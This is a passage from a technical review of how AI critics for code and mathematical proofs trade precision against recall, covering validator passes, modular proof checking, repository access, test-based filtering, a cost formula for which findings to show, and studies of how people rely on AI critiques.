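| Validation passes | Real flaws | Careless inventions | Shared misconceptions | Precision |
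|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 80 | 20 | 33% |
| 1 | 45 | 8 | 18 | 63% |
| 2 | 40.5 | 0.8 | 16.2 | 70% |
| 3 | 36.5 | 0.1 | 14.6 | 71% |

The first pass is a clear improvement. The third pass removes four real flaws and about two false ones, because the validator accepts nearly all the false claims that remain. One example is the invented OpenSSL vulnerability described earlier, which ten dedicated reviewers confirmed.

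Using the same model for both passes can still work well. In the main tests at the 5% limit, OSVerify used one model for both passes, without a trained validator, and caught 3 to 32 percentage points more of the flawed solutions than voting did. A validator from another model family mainly adds a chance to catch errors that models in the first family share. In Agarwal's work, the critic from another family eliminated only about five candidates, all of which had survived the earlier stages.

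Validators also reject true flaws that are hard to demonstrate. Checking a flaw is not easier than finding it when the check itself requires a search. For example, confirming the real flaw in the image-color library, which Agarwal's agents unanimously dismissed, meant searching for a much smaller file that would trigger it. A validator told to reject anything it cannot confirm will reject such flaws first.

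### Why a repeated review is not a validation

Asking a critic to review the same work again is different from asking it to judge each of its claims. *Cross-Context Review* tested this with 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation text, each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed them under several conditions, three of which appear below.

| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | Findings per item | Precision | Recall |
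|---|---|---|---|
| Once, in the session that produced the text | 5.6 | 26.2% | 28.3% |
| Twice, in that same session | 5.5 | 21.0% | 22.7% |
| Once, in a new session | 4.5 | 31.5% | 27.1% |

The repeated review had lower precision and recall than the single review. The paper suggests that the second look added noise, but the number of findings hardly changed, so the model seems to have replaced some correct findings with wrong ones. The drop may also be due to chance. The difference in F1 between the two reviews was not significant in the one run where the paper tested it (*p* = 0.11). The averages for the single review also exclude a run whose records the author could not verify.

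The new session had a higher F1 than the repeated review (28.6% against 21.7%), and the difference remained when the runs were averaged (*p* = 0.004). Its F1 was not significantly higher than the single review's. Language complicates both comparisons because the model wrote its reviews in English in the new session and in Korean in the original one. The results give some support to running a validator in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced the work, but the model did not have to accept or reject specific claims in any condition.

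## Smaller pieces, more context and running the code

A second pass can reject a fabricated flaw only if it can detect that the claim is false. If the disproving fact is in a file that neither the proposer nor the validator has read, the validator may accept the claim too, and more votes will not help. A developer then has to change how much text the critic reads at once, which files it can open, or whether it can run the program.

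### What causes false claims about code

Zeng and colleagues examined the causes of 100 false positives that concerned code's behaviour rather than its maintainability. The false positives came from PR-Review, a tool that gives a model, here Gemini-2.5-Pro, the changed lines of a pull request and a carefully structured prompt. Three researchers independently labelled the cause of each false positive and then agreed on common categories.

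| Cause of the false claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Applied a programming rule without regard to the surrounding code | 48% |
| Treated a large change as a risk in itself | 17% |
| Too vague to act on | 16% |
| Did not know a convention of the project or field | 13% |
| Objected to a deliberate departure from usual practice | 3% |
| Other | 3% |

In one case from the largest group, a change to the astronomy library Astropy unpacked a variable into separate arguments by writing `*result`. The tool warned that this could raise a `TypeError`, as happens when Python cannot unpack a value. But the same commit had built the variable as a tuple, a fixed list of values that Python can always unpack, so the error could not occur.

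The line that disproves the claim was in the same commit, so it was probably in the tool's input too, since PR-Review leaves out files only when a pull request is too long for the model. The 48% therefore includes both claims where the model lacked the relevant code and claims where it had the code but did not use it. Giving the model more files would help only with the first kind.

In a different kind of case, from the 13% group, the tool objected to the expression `is S.true` in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. This is the library's standard way to check a symbolic truth value without causing an error. The changed lines alone may not show this convention, so a validator that reads only those lines could easily repeat the mistake.

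The vague comments and the general alarm at large changes together make up a third of the sample, and they look easier to fix by selection or better instructions. A validator can reject a request to "verify" some new logic without reading another file, because the request names no flaw.

### Access to the repository is not enough

SWR-Bench also tests whether more context helps. One of its reviewers, LLM-Review, gives a model the changed lines and a simple prompt. Another, SWR-Agent, lets the model use tools to explore the whole repository.

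| | Precision | Recall | Claims per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, changed lines only | 8.0% | 21.3% | 2.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, repository tools | 9.9% | 19.1% | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, changed lines only | 9.9% | 14.3% | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, repository tools | 8.3% | 22.7% | 2.6 |

With the tools, Gemini produced fewer claims and Claude produced more, and neither model improved on both precision and recall. Only about 7% of Claude's additional claims were correct, a lower rate than without tools. PR-Review's prompt helped Gemini more than the tools did, raising its precision to 16.7% and its recall to 23.2% without any access to the repository.

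These are 2025 models, and newer ones are much better agents. The result still shows that a model with access to a repository may not open the relevant file, or may find new things to criticize as it explores.

### Rewriting a proof as self-contained modules

When the critic instead has every relevant fact but overlooks one in a long text, a developer can divide the work into smaller pieces. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) do this for mathematics in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. In formal languages such as Lean, a computer checks each lemma against its stated premises. Translating research mathematics into Lean can take months or years, so the researchers keep this structure but write the proofs in ordinary language.

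They divide a proof into modules. Each module is a triple (*P*, *c*, *π*) made up of the premises *P*, the conclusion *c* and the argument *π* that leads from *P* to *c*. Two diagrams connect the modules. One records which other modules' conclusions each module uses, and it can't contain loops because they would make the argument circular. The other records which modules inherit definitions, so that a phrase like "let *S* be a vector space" can cover a whole group of lemmas.

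The procedure has four steps:

1. A model rewrites the proof as modules, with instructions not to repair or strengthen anything. Further calls compare the rewrite with the original and send back any discrepancies.
2. For each module, a separate call decides whether the argument establishes the conclusion. This call sees the module's premises and the statements of the results it uses, which it assumes to be correct. The researchers call this step Block Verification.
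3. A calibrator, which is another call to the same model, reads all the reported errors and decides which ones count, following a written standard of strictness.
4. The whole process runs *k* times, and any-vote combines the results.

For example, in an attempted solution to a 2024 olympiad problem, a lemma proves that a set *S* cannot contain both *d* and −*d*. A later argument uses the lemma as if it proved that all nonzero members of *S* have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the lemma but has members of opposite sign. A critic reading the entire solution has to retrieve the lemma's exact wording from earlier in the text, whereas the call that checks the later module has the two statements side by side.

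Barkallah and colleagues also prove a limit on how much each call has to read. If every premise, conclusion and argument has a length of at most *L*, and definitions pass down through at most *D* levels, the text for one module is at most a constant times

*L*(*L* + *D* + 1).

The formula does not include the number of modules, so a proof with 500 modules needs more calls than one with 50, but not longer inputs per call. This matters because language models tend to perform worse on longer inputs. The theorem concerns only input length, and a short module can still contain a step that is hard to judge.

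### One voting rule, two curves

The comparison method is a direct judge, in which the same model reads the whole proof in one call and lists its errors. Both methods use any-vote over *k* runs, so raising *k* moves each along its own precision-recall curve, usually towards higher recall and lower precision. Because the voting rule is the same, any gap between the curves must come from what happens within a run.

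Barkallah and colleagues found that the modular method's curve lay above the judge's on all three test sets. On the 200 competition solutions in Hard2Verify, with GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs, both methods found around 90% of the incorrect steps, but the modular method wrongly flagged 28% fewer correct steps.

FirstProofGradingBench consists of 16 AI-written proofs of research-level results, in which expert referees found 24 errors. Both methods used GPT-5.5 and could search the web for the exact statements of cited theorems.

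| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judge, one run | 54% | 76% |
| Modular method, one run | 66% | 77% |

Additional runs raised the modular method's recall to 71% but left the judge's almost unchanged. The judge seems to miss the same errors each time, so voting over more runs adds little.

The two single runs differ by about three errors out of 24. A language model also decided which reported errors matched the referees'. When the researchers checked eight of the matches it had accepted for the modular method, they disagreed with two. They did not describe a similar check for the judge, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

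ArxivMathGradingBench is a harder benchmark of 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that their authors later acknowledged in revision notes. In an initial test on 35 of the papers, both methods missed roughly half the known errors after eight runs. On the full set, the modular method still missed about 40%, though it found more than the judge and made fewer claims that matched no known error. The answer key is incomplete, so the measured precision is a lower bound.

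The scoring also has an error in the other direction. On this set and on Hard2Verify, a claim counts as correct if it names the right place, whatever reason it gives, so a critic that invents a flaw in a lemma gets full credit if the lemma contains a different, real flaw. FirstProofGradingBench requires the claim to identify the same defect the referee found, so it gives the most direct evidence about fabrication, although it is the smallest of the three sets.

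### Which stage does the work

Barkallah and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and repeated the test on Hard2Verify.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| No comparison of the rewrite with the original | Slightly worse than the full method |
| Rewritten proof, checked in a single call | Better than the direct judge, worse than the full method |
| No calibrator: every reported error counts | Worse than the direct judge |
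| No rewrite: one call per original step, with the whole solution in view | Higher precision and lower recall than the judge at the same number of runs |
| No rewrite: one call per original step, with only that step and the problem in view | Worse on both measures than the version above |

Rewriting the proof to state every premise helps even without separate checks. The rewrite adds no facts, but it seems to make errors easier to notice.

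Separate checks without a calibrator do more harm than good. A call that sees only one module will flag reasoning as missing when the original proof supplies it elsewhere, or flag mistakes that the rewrite introduced. The calibrator removes many of these flags, so the method depends on the same kind of second pass as OSVerify. But on Hard2Verify the calibrator does more than filter flags, because it also regrades every original step and may report errors that the module checks missed.

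The last two rows show that smaller pieces do not help by themselves. Judging each step separately with the whole solution in view took about as many calls as checking modules, but the model flagged so few flaws that it took six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to match the recall of a single call to the direct judge. Hiding the rest of the solution made the results worse, because a step often depends on something established earlier.

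Code reviewers that read each block of changed lines separately also do badly. On SWR-Bench, Llama-Reviewer made nearly five claims per pull request, with a precision of 4.3%. It uses a small, old model, which may explain much of the result.

One run of the modular method on a competition solution costs about 17 cents, compared with 2 cents for the direct judge. For a research paper, it costs 97 cents, compared with 9 cents. Barkallah and colleagues argue that more computing power would not close the gap in performance, because the judge's curve stays below the modular method's as *k* grows. Their argument is convincing for any-vote, but it doesn't rule out a better use of the same money, such as keeping only the errors that several direct readings report.

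The ablations also don't test a cheaper design, having the calibrator check the direct judge's reported errors. Calibration accounted for only 14% of the cost on Hard2Verify, but without it the method lost its whole advantage. If calibration improved the direct judge by a similar amount, it would provide much of the benefit without the rewrite.

### OpenAI's reviewer for whole repositories

OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex gives stronger evidence for repository access than SWR-Agent does. *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (OpenAI, 2025) describes GPT-5-Codex as a version of GPT-5 trained for programming and code review that follows dependencies through the code and runs code and tests to check behavior. Experienced engineers rated its comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects for correctness and importance.

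Trębacz and colleagues report that GPT-5, given a default prompt and only the changed lines, identified many high-impact problems but also raised many false alarms. When they gave it access to the repository and let it execute code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. The model stayed the same, so the improvement came from the added evidence and not from training. However, they introduced the two kinds of access together and do not say how much each contributed.

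Training improved the results further, and GPT-5-Codex's comments were less likely to be incorrect or unimportant. Some of that gain may come from the model making fewer comments, since OpenAI trained it for a higher ratio of useful to useless comments and chose to accept somewhat lower recall when it deployed the reviewer.

The precision-recall curves mentioned earlier are better evidence, because GPT-5.1-Codex beat GPT-5 on both measures. The cause is less certain, since the plot's description leaves open whether GPT-5 also had repository access and the special supporting software. If it did, the improvement comes from training and the newer model; otherwise, it also includes the effect of the added context.

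The human raters can also lack context. In a talk about the project, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers find it hard to tell whether a comment is correct when they do not maintain the code. She had dismissed comments on her own old code, then found after an hour's investigation that the reviewer was right. Raters who make this mistake count true claims as false alarms. This probably happens more often with a reviewer that has repository access, because its claims can depend on files the rater has not read.

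Trębacz and colleagues also tested how much compute the reviewer needs. They collected problems that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, then varied how much compute GPT-5.1-Codex could use to look for them. Even with little compute, it found a large share of the serious ones. They report that more compute mostly improved calibration and reduced false alarms.

The published charts from this test show only recall on the known problems, so they do not support the statement about false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that the test cannot be used to check whether a new claim is correct. The known problems also came from an earlier model's reports, so the test favors flaws that such models find easily.

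Recall was lower for code written by Codex than for code written by people, and it fell faster as the budget shrank. When Codex wrote the code, the reviewer and the author are the same underlying model, which again raises the concern that they share blind spots. In everyday use, authors changed their code after 46% of the comments on Codex-written pull requests and 53% of those on human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. Neither rate measures precision, because an author may ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one.

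### Keeping only the bugs that a test reproduces

Even a reviewer with the whole repository lacks some context. Trębacz gives the developer's intentions and the program's full runtime environment as examples. Running the program can settle some of the remaining questions. In the Astropy case, a test that called the function would have shown that no `TypeError` occurs.

The strictest way to use execution is to have a model write a test for each claimed bug and keep the claim only if the test fails in the way the claim predicts. This removes convincing but false claims that every voter would accept, such as the supposed OpenSSL vulnerability. It also removes claims about real flaws for which the model cannot write a test.

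Suppose a critic makes 120 claims, of which 60 are right, and tests divide them as follows.

| Result of the test | Real flaws | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the claimed bug | 40 | 5 |
| Runs and shows no fault | 4 | 35 |
| No usable test | 16 | 20 |

Keeping only the reproduced claims raises precision from 50% to 89% but loses a third of the real flaws. Dropping only the claims whose tests show no fault gives a precision of 69% and loses 4 of the 60 real flaws. Test writing fails for 27% of the real flaws and 33% of the false claims, so a failure is weak evidence about whether a claim is true. The first rule still treats it the same as a test that contradicts the claim.

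No 2026 study appears to report both the precision gained by the strict rule and the real flaws lost because no test was possible. The closest is the evaluation of EVIDENT, described earlier. EVIDENT roughly doubled the share of warnings that were real bugs and lost none of the 40 real bugs, but with a sample that small, its true rate of loss could be as high as about 7%. Each warning pointed to a specific possible fault, which probably made tests easier to build than they would be for a critic's free-form claims.

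A failing test does not prove that the code is wrong. The model that writes the test has to decide what the program should do, and it may repeat the misunderstanding that led to the claim. A deliberate change to a program's behavior will also fail a test written for the old behavior.

Engineers at Meta had this problem with a system that generates tests meant to fail on faulty code changes. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) reports that they examined 600 test failures by hand to learn what false alarms look like. They looked at the code change, the test and its execution record, and asked the developers who wrote the changes about the most promising cases. The system caught several important bugs before they reached users, but a test failure alone was not enough to distinguish these bugs from false alarms.

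*Learning Globally Reusable Skills for Coding Agents* (2026) counts a generated test as a success only if it fails because of the known bug. A test that fails for another reason is a false positive, and one that reveals no bug is a miss. Every function in this part of the study contains a bug, so the scores do not measure how often such tests would fail on correct code.

Running the code can also be inconclusive. Dong had a model extract the inputs named in a critic's findings, then ran both the criticized program and a reference solution on them. For programs that had passed their hidden tests, Dong found no evidence that the critic's findings pointed to inputs where the two programs behaved differently. Dong does not conclude that the findings were false. Two programs can behave differently without either breaking the specification, and matching behavior on one input does not rule out a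 fault on another.

A test may not run the code it is supposed to check. Reviews of Dong's own work found a test named after a code path that it never called. If a filter of this kind counted such a test's passing as evidence, it would delete a claim that nobody had checked.

*PROBE* (2026) avoids this by requiring evidence for rejection. GPT-5.6 Terra audited a collection of historical bugs for false entries. It could run the code, including any program written to reproduce the bug, but it could drop an entry only by citing an accepted kind of evidence, which excluded the message that accompanied the original fix. A bug that the auditor can neither reproduce nor refute therefore stays in the collection.

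The choice of default matters most for flaws that no test can show, such as a confusing structure or a design that will be hard to maintain. On SWR-Bench, only 31.8% of the known flaws concern how the software behaves. A filter that required a failing test would discard nearly all of the others, even if the critic had identified them correctly.

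## Choosing how many flaws to report

Discarding every claim that a test cannot confirm makes sense only if a false claim costs the reader more than a missed flaw. Trębacz and colleagues describe this choice as the expected value of showing one finding to a developer:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Let *p* be the probability that the claim is right, *S* the cost saved by catching the flaw now, and *V* the cost of checking the claim, which the reader pays either way. *F* is the further damage from a false alarm, such as a needless change to working code. The claim is worth showing if

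*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F* > 0,

which rearranges to

*p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

If catching a flaw saves 60 minutes, checking a claim takes 5, and a false alarm wastes 10 more, the cut-off is 15/70, or 0.21. If a false alarm wastes 60 extra minutes instead of 10, the cut-off rises to 65/120, or 0.54.

The critic from the discussion of confidence thresholds made 160 claims, and half of them were correct. The table gives the total value, in minutes, of showing its most confident claims.

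| Claims shown | Right | False | Value if *F* = 10 | Value if *F* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80 | 80 | 3,200 | −800 |
| 120 | 72 | 48 | **3,240** | 840 |
| 80 | 56 | 24 | 2,720 | **1,520** |
| 40 | 34 | 6 | 1,780 | 1,480 |

The 40 least confident claims are right 20% of the time, just under the first cut-off, so dropping them helps slightly. The next 40 are right 40% of the time, which is enough to justify keeping them when *F* is 10 but not when *F* is 60.

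The rule applies to each claim's own probability, not to the precision of the whole list. A list of 120 claims has a precision of 0.60, above the 0.54 cut-off, but with *F* at 60 its last 40 claims waste 680 minutes. The rule also requires the true probability. This critic is overconfident, so a developer who applied the cut-off to its stated confidence would show too many claims.

The cut-off should also vary with severity. If a security hole would take 1,000 minutes to deal with later, a claim about it is worth showing at a probability of 6%, even with *F* at 60. If leaving a flaw in place would waste less time than checking the claim, the claim isn't worth showing at any probability. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook.

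### What the formula leaves out

The formula sets no limit on the reader's time. When *F* is 10, it favors showing 120 claims, which would take ten hours to check. A reader with two hours can check only 24, so the critic should start with the claims that have the highest expected gain per minute of checking.

It also assumes that claims are independent. A second claim about the same flaw adds no value, and if two false claims rest on the same misreading of a function, checking one settles both. False alarms can also reduce the value of later claims, because a reader who has met several may stop reading. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people bypass a noisy reviewer, which would reduce its practical recall to zero.

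Reporting no flaws can also do harm. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. If a developer skips a careful reading because the critic reported nothing, the code may end up worse than it would have with no review. The formula leaves out this harm because it counts only the findings that the critic shows.

### Training, deployed review and rare discoveries

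When a critic checks answers during training, no person verifies its claims, so *V* is close to zero. Wrongly penalizing one good answer among many also does little harm. With *V* at 0, *F* at 2 and *S* at 60, the cut-off is only 3%. Trębacz and colleagues therefore accept over-sensitive checks when they train models to write code. These checks can also use extra information about the task, so they do not depend on guesses about what the developer wanted.

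*F* is not zero even in training, because a model that learns to satisfy an over-sensitive critic may start to write overly cautious or stylized code. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat the reviewer for human developers as a separate training task.

For that reviewer they chose high precision and accepted somewhat lower recall. It comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote entirely by itself in the cloud. Authors change the code in response to 52.7% of all its comments, and over 80% of user reactions are positive. The choice of cut-off depends on whether the reviewer's least certain comments are useful enough to report, which these averages cannot show.

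In a search for rare valid solutions, the critic rejects whole candidates and experts read only the ones it passes, so a false alarm can lose a discovery. The formula from Nie and colleagues introduced earlier gives the experts' workload as the number of candidates they read for each valid one retained.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates are valid. Without a critic, experts read 100 candidates for each valid one. The table uses the recall that OSVerify achieved on Putnam100 with gpt-oss-120b and a trained validator. It assumes that OSVerify rejects as many valid candidates as the limit allows.

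| Limit on valid candidates rejected | Recall on flawed candidates | Valid candidates retained | Candidates read | Read per valid candidate retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.8% | 10 | 151 | 15.1 |
| 5% | 89.6% | 9.5 | 112 | 11.8 |
| 10% | 92.3% | 9 | 85 | 9.5 |

The last column improves as the limit loosens, but the experts find fewer valid solutions. Raising the limit from 0% to 5% saves about 38 readings and loses half a valid solution on average, or one for every 76 readings saved. The stricter limit suits a team willing to read 76 more candidates to find one more valid solution. Because the workload formula does not count lost solutions, Nie and colleagues fix the limit first and then minimize the reading.

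### What people do with a critique they are given

In most uses, a person decides which of the critic's claims to act on. In McAleese and colleagues' experiment, contractors started with a review form that already contained CriticGPT's comments, and they deleted comments more often than they added them.

On naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's code, these teams wrote critiques about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and much more comprehensive than those of people working alone. Their rate of nitpicks and fabricated flaws was lower than CriticGPT's but higher than that of people working alone. The teams therefore achieved a better tradeoff between comprehensiveness and spurious flaws than the models did alone.

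Jain and colleagues read the same experiment less favorably, as a case in which the team could not outperform the AI alone. The two readings are compatible, because the people removed spurious claims but did not help find more bugs. The overall ratings show no benefit from the team either. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time and the teams' critiques 60.4% of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

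If readers delete comments readily but seldom add any, a critic should lean toward reporting more flaws, because a reader can remove a false claim but will probably not find a flaw the critic left out. This argument works only if the claims readers delete are the false ones, and other evidence on that is less encouraging.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers review small programs with planted problems under three conditions. The developers either worked alone, started from a GPT-4 review that contained 42% of the planted problems on average, or started from a review that contained all of them and was presented by the researchers as automatic.

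| | Working alone | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the review provided (average) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Problems in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found (typical) | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Developers kept 89% of GPT-4's points on average. They reported more problems than developers working alone, but mostly minor ones. They found no more of the planted problems, even though GPT-4's comments covered nearly half of them. They mainly commented on the lines GPT-4 had already pointed to. Neither kind of review saved time, because the developers had to interpret each comment and check it against the code.

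The complete review was shorter and more useful than GPT-4's, so the choice of claims mattered more than their number. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing an automatic review only after the developer has submitted their own comments. The developer would search the whole program before seeing the review, and the critic could still add what the developer missed.

A person also cannot make up for a critic that misses the decisive flaw, which is the most likely reason that critiques did not significantly help in the programming-contest test described earlier. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the cause was an imbalance in computing power between solving and critiquing, because they sampled ChatGPT many times to get solutions to such hard problems but sampled only one critique of each solution. The result may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026. Contractors' accuracy fell steeply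 as the problems got harder, and McAleese and colleagues expect the same test to be informative once critics are capable enough.

### Studies that vary the assistant's setting

The most direct test of how an operating point affects people comes from medicine, and it used image-recognition software instead of a language model. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* (Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues, 2026), six radiologists read chest X-rays from 375 patients, viewing each image first without the software and then with its marks. They did this once with the software at a sensitive setting and once at a stricter one, at least a month apart. The table shows the results for nodules and other lung opacities.

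| | Sensitive setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone, recall | 97.1% | 92.8% |
| Software alone, false-alarm rate | 61.0% | 45.3% |
| Radiologists' recall, without → with marks | 88.7% → 92.0% | 87.9% → 91.1% |
| Radiologists' false-alarm rate, without → with marks | 45.2% → 47.7% | 40.9% → 42.7% |

With the marks, the radiologists' false-alarm rate was five points lower at the stricter setting, and their recall was about the same. Tomiyama and colleagues conclude that the setting influences readers, but most of the gap existed before the radiologists saw any marks. Compared with their own unassisted readings, their false-alarm rate rose by 2.5 points at the sensitive setting and 1.8 at the stricter one, while recall rose by just over three points at each. A 16-point difference between the two settings thus changed the readers' false-alarm rate by less than one point.

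The radiologists apparently ignored most of the extra marks. They had formed an opinion before seeing any, which probably made the marks easier to ignore. This supports the advice of Tufano and colleagues to let people review first. Among the three most experienced readers, only the stricter setting significantly improved recall. Tomiyama and colleagues suggest that these readers may have relied on the software less because it made so many marks.

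Studies of translation also find that better error highlights do not necessarily produce better human work. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators machine translations to correct. Some texts had no highlights, some had highlights from one of two automatic methods, and some had highlights based on other professionals' edits. No type of highlight made the translators consistently faster, and the human-made highlights made only a modest difference compared with the automatic ones. Only three translators per language worked with each type, and their individual speeds mattered more than the highlights.

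Another translation study supports using a high-recall assistant. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had a model mark as many likely errors as possible before people judged each translation. The time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, the quality of the judgments stayed the same, and people showed little tendency to accept wrong marks. Similarly, in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters who revised existing error marks changed automatic ones more than human ones. A main benefit of the revision was finding errors missed the first time.

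The cost formula helps explain why high recall works there. A translator can check a marked phrase in seconds, so *V* is small and a low cut-off makes sense. Checking an alleged bug in an unfamiliar library takes much longer and sometimes doesn't settle whether the bug is real. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a test set whose developers prompted a model to suggest as many errors as possible, then removed the false ones by hand. Although they were experts in the task, they sometimes could not tell whether a suggested error was real.

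### When readers trust the critic too much

The formula also assumes that a person who checks a claim reaches the right verdict. Jain and colleagues had raters fact-check the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, with different forms of AI assistance. When the AI's verdict was correct, raters who saw only its search results and quoted evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the AI was wrong, the evidence made no significant difference. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made raters less accurate than those without help when it was wrong.

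For a critic, this suggests attaching the relevant line of code or test output to each claim and leaving out the critic's confidence and overall verdict. In a later round with more practiced raters, however, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence reduced their accuracy. A developer may therefore need to show experienced reviewers less than new ones.

Jain and colleagues also used the AI's confidence to decide which sentences people should check. People with access to the evidence judged the 280 uncertain sentences, and the AI judged the other 1,638. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

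Warning readers that a model can be wrong is not enough. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model was usually but not always correct. In one study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. In the other, participants who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers did better on questions the model had got wrong, but not overall.

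Over-reliance can also distort the choice of cut-off. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts, some of whom saw suggestions from a language model. Those who saw suggestions adopted many of them and felt more confident. The model scored much higher against their labels than against labels from people who had not seen its suggestions. A developer who estimates *p* by asking readers to confirm a critic's claims may similarly overestimate *p* and show too many claims. Having people label the answers before they see the critique would avoid this problem.

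Shared critiques may also make reviewers' ratings more alike. In a trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are far too few to establish an effect, but if reviewers do converge, adding more of them provides less protection against a convincing fabricated flaw.

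### The experiment that would settle the balance for training

McAleese and colleagues state that they do not know which balance of comprehensiveness and fabrication in a critic would most improve the work of people who rate answers for RLHF. Their ideal experiment would run a separate RLHF data collection for each operating point. Contractors would rate answers with the help of critiques produced at that operating point, and those ratings would train an assistant. The researchers would then compare the assistants. They judged this too expensive, and no one appears to have published such an experiment since.

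They instead assume that catching more bugs leads to better ratings and so to a better assistant. They acknowledge that this could fail, because a critic may remove some human biases but introduce others. If a critic repeatedly invents the same objection to a sound programming technique, and raters believe it, the assistant will learn to avoid that technique.

A cheaper experiment could answer part of the question. Researchers could randomly give contractors critiques with two, three, four or five highlights, on programs that tests have already shown to be right or wrong, and measure how often each group judges the programs correctly. This would show which number of highlights best helps people judge programs, though not necessarily which is best for the assistant trained on their judgments.
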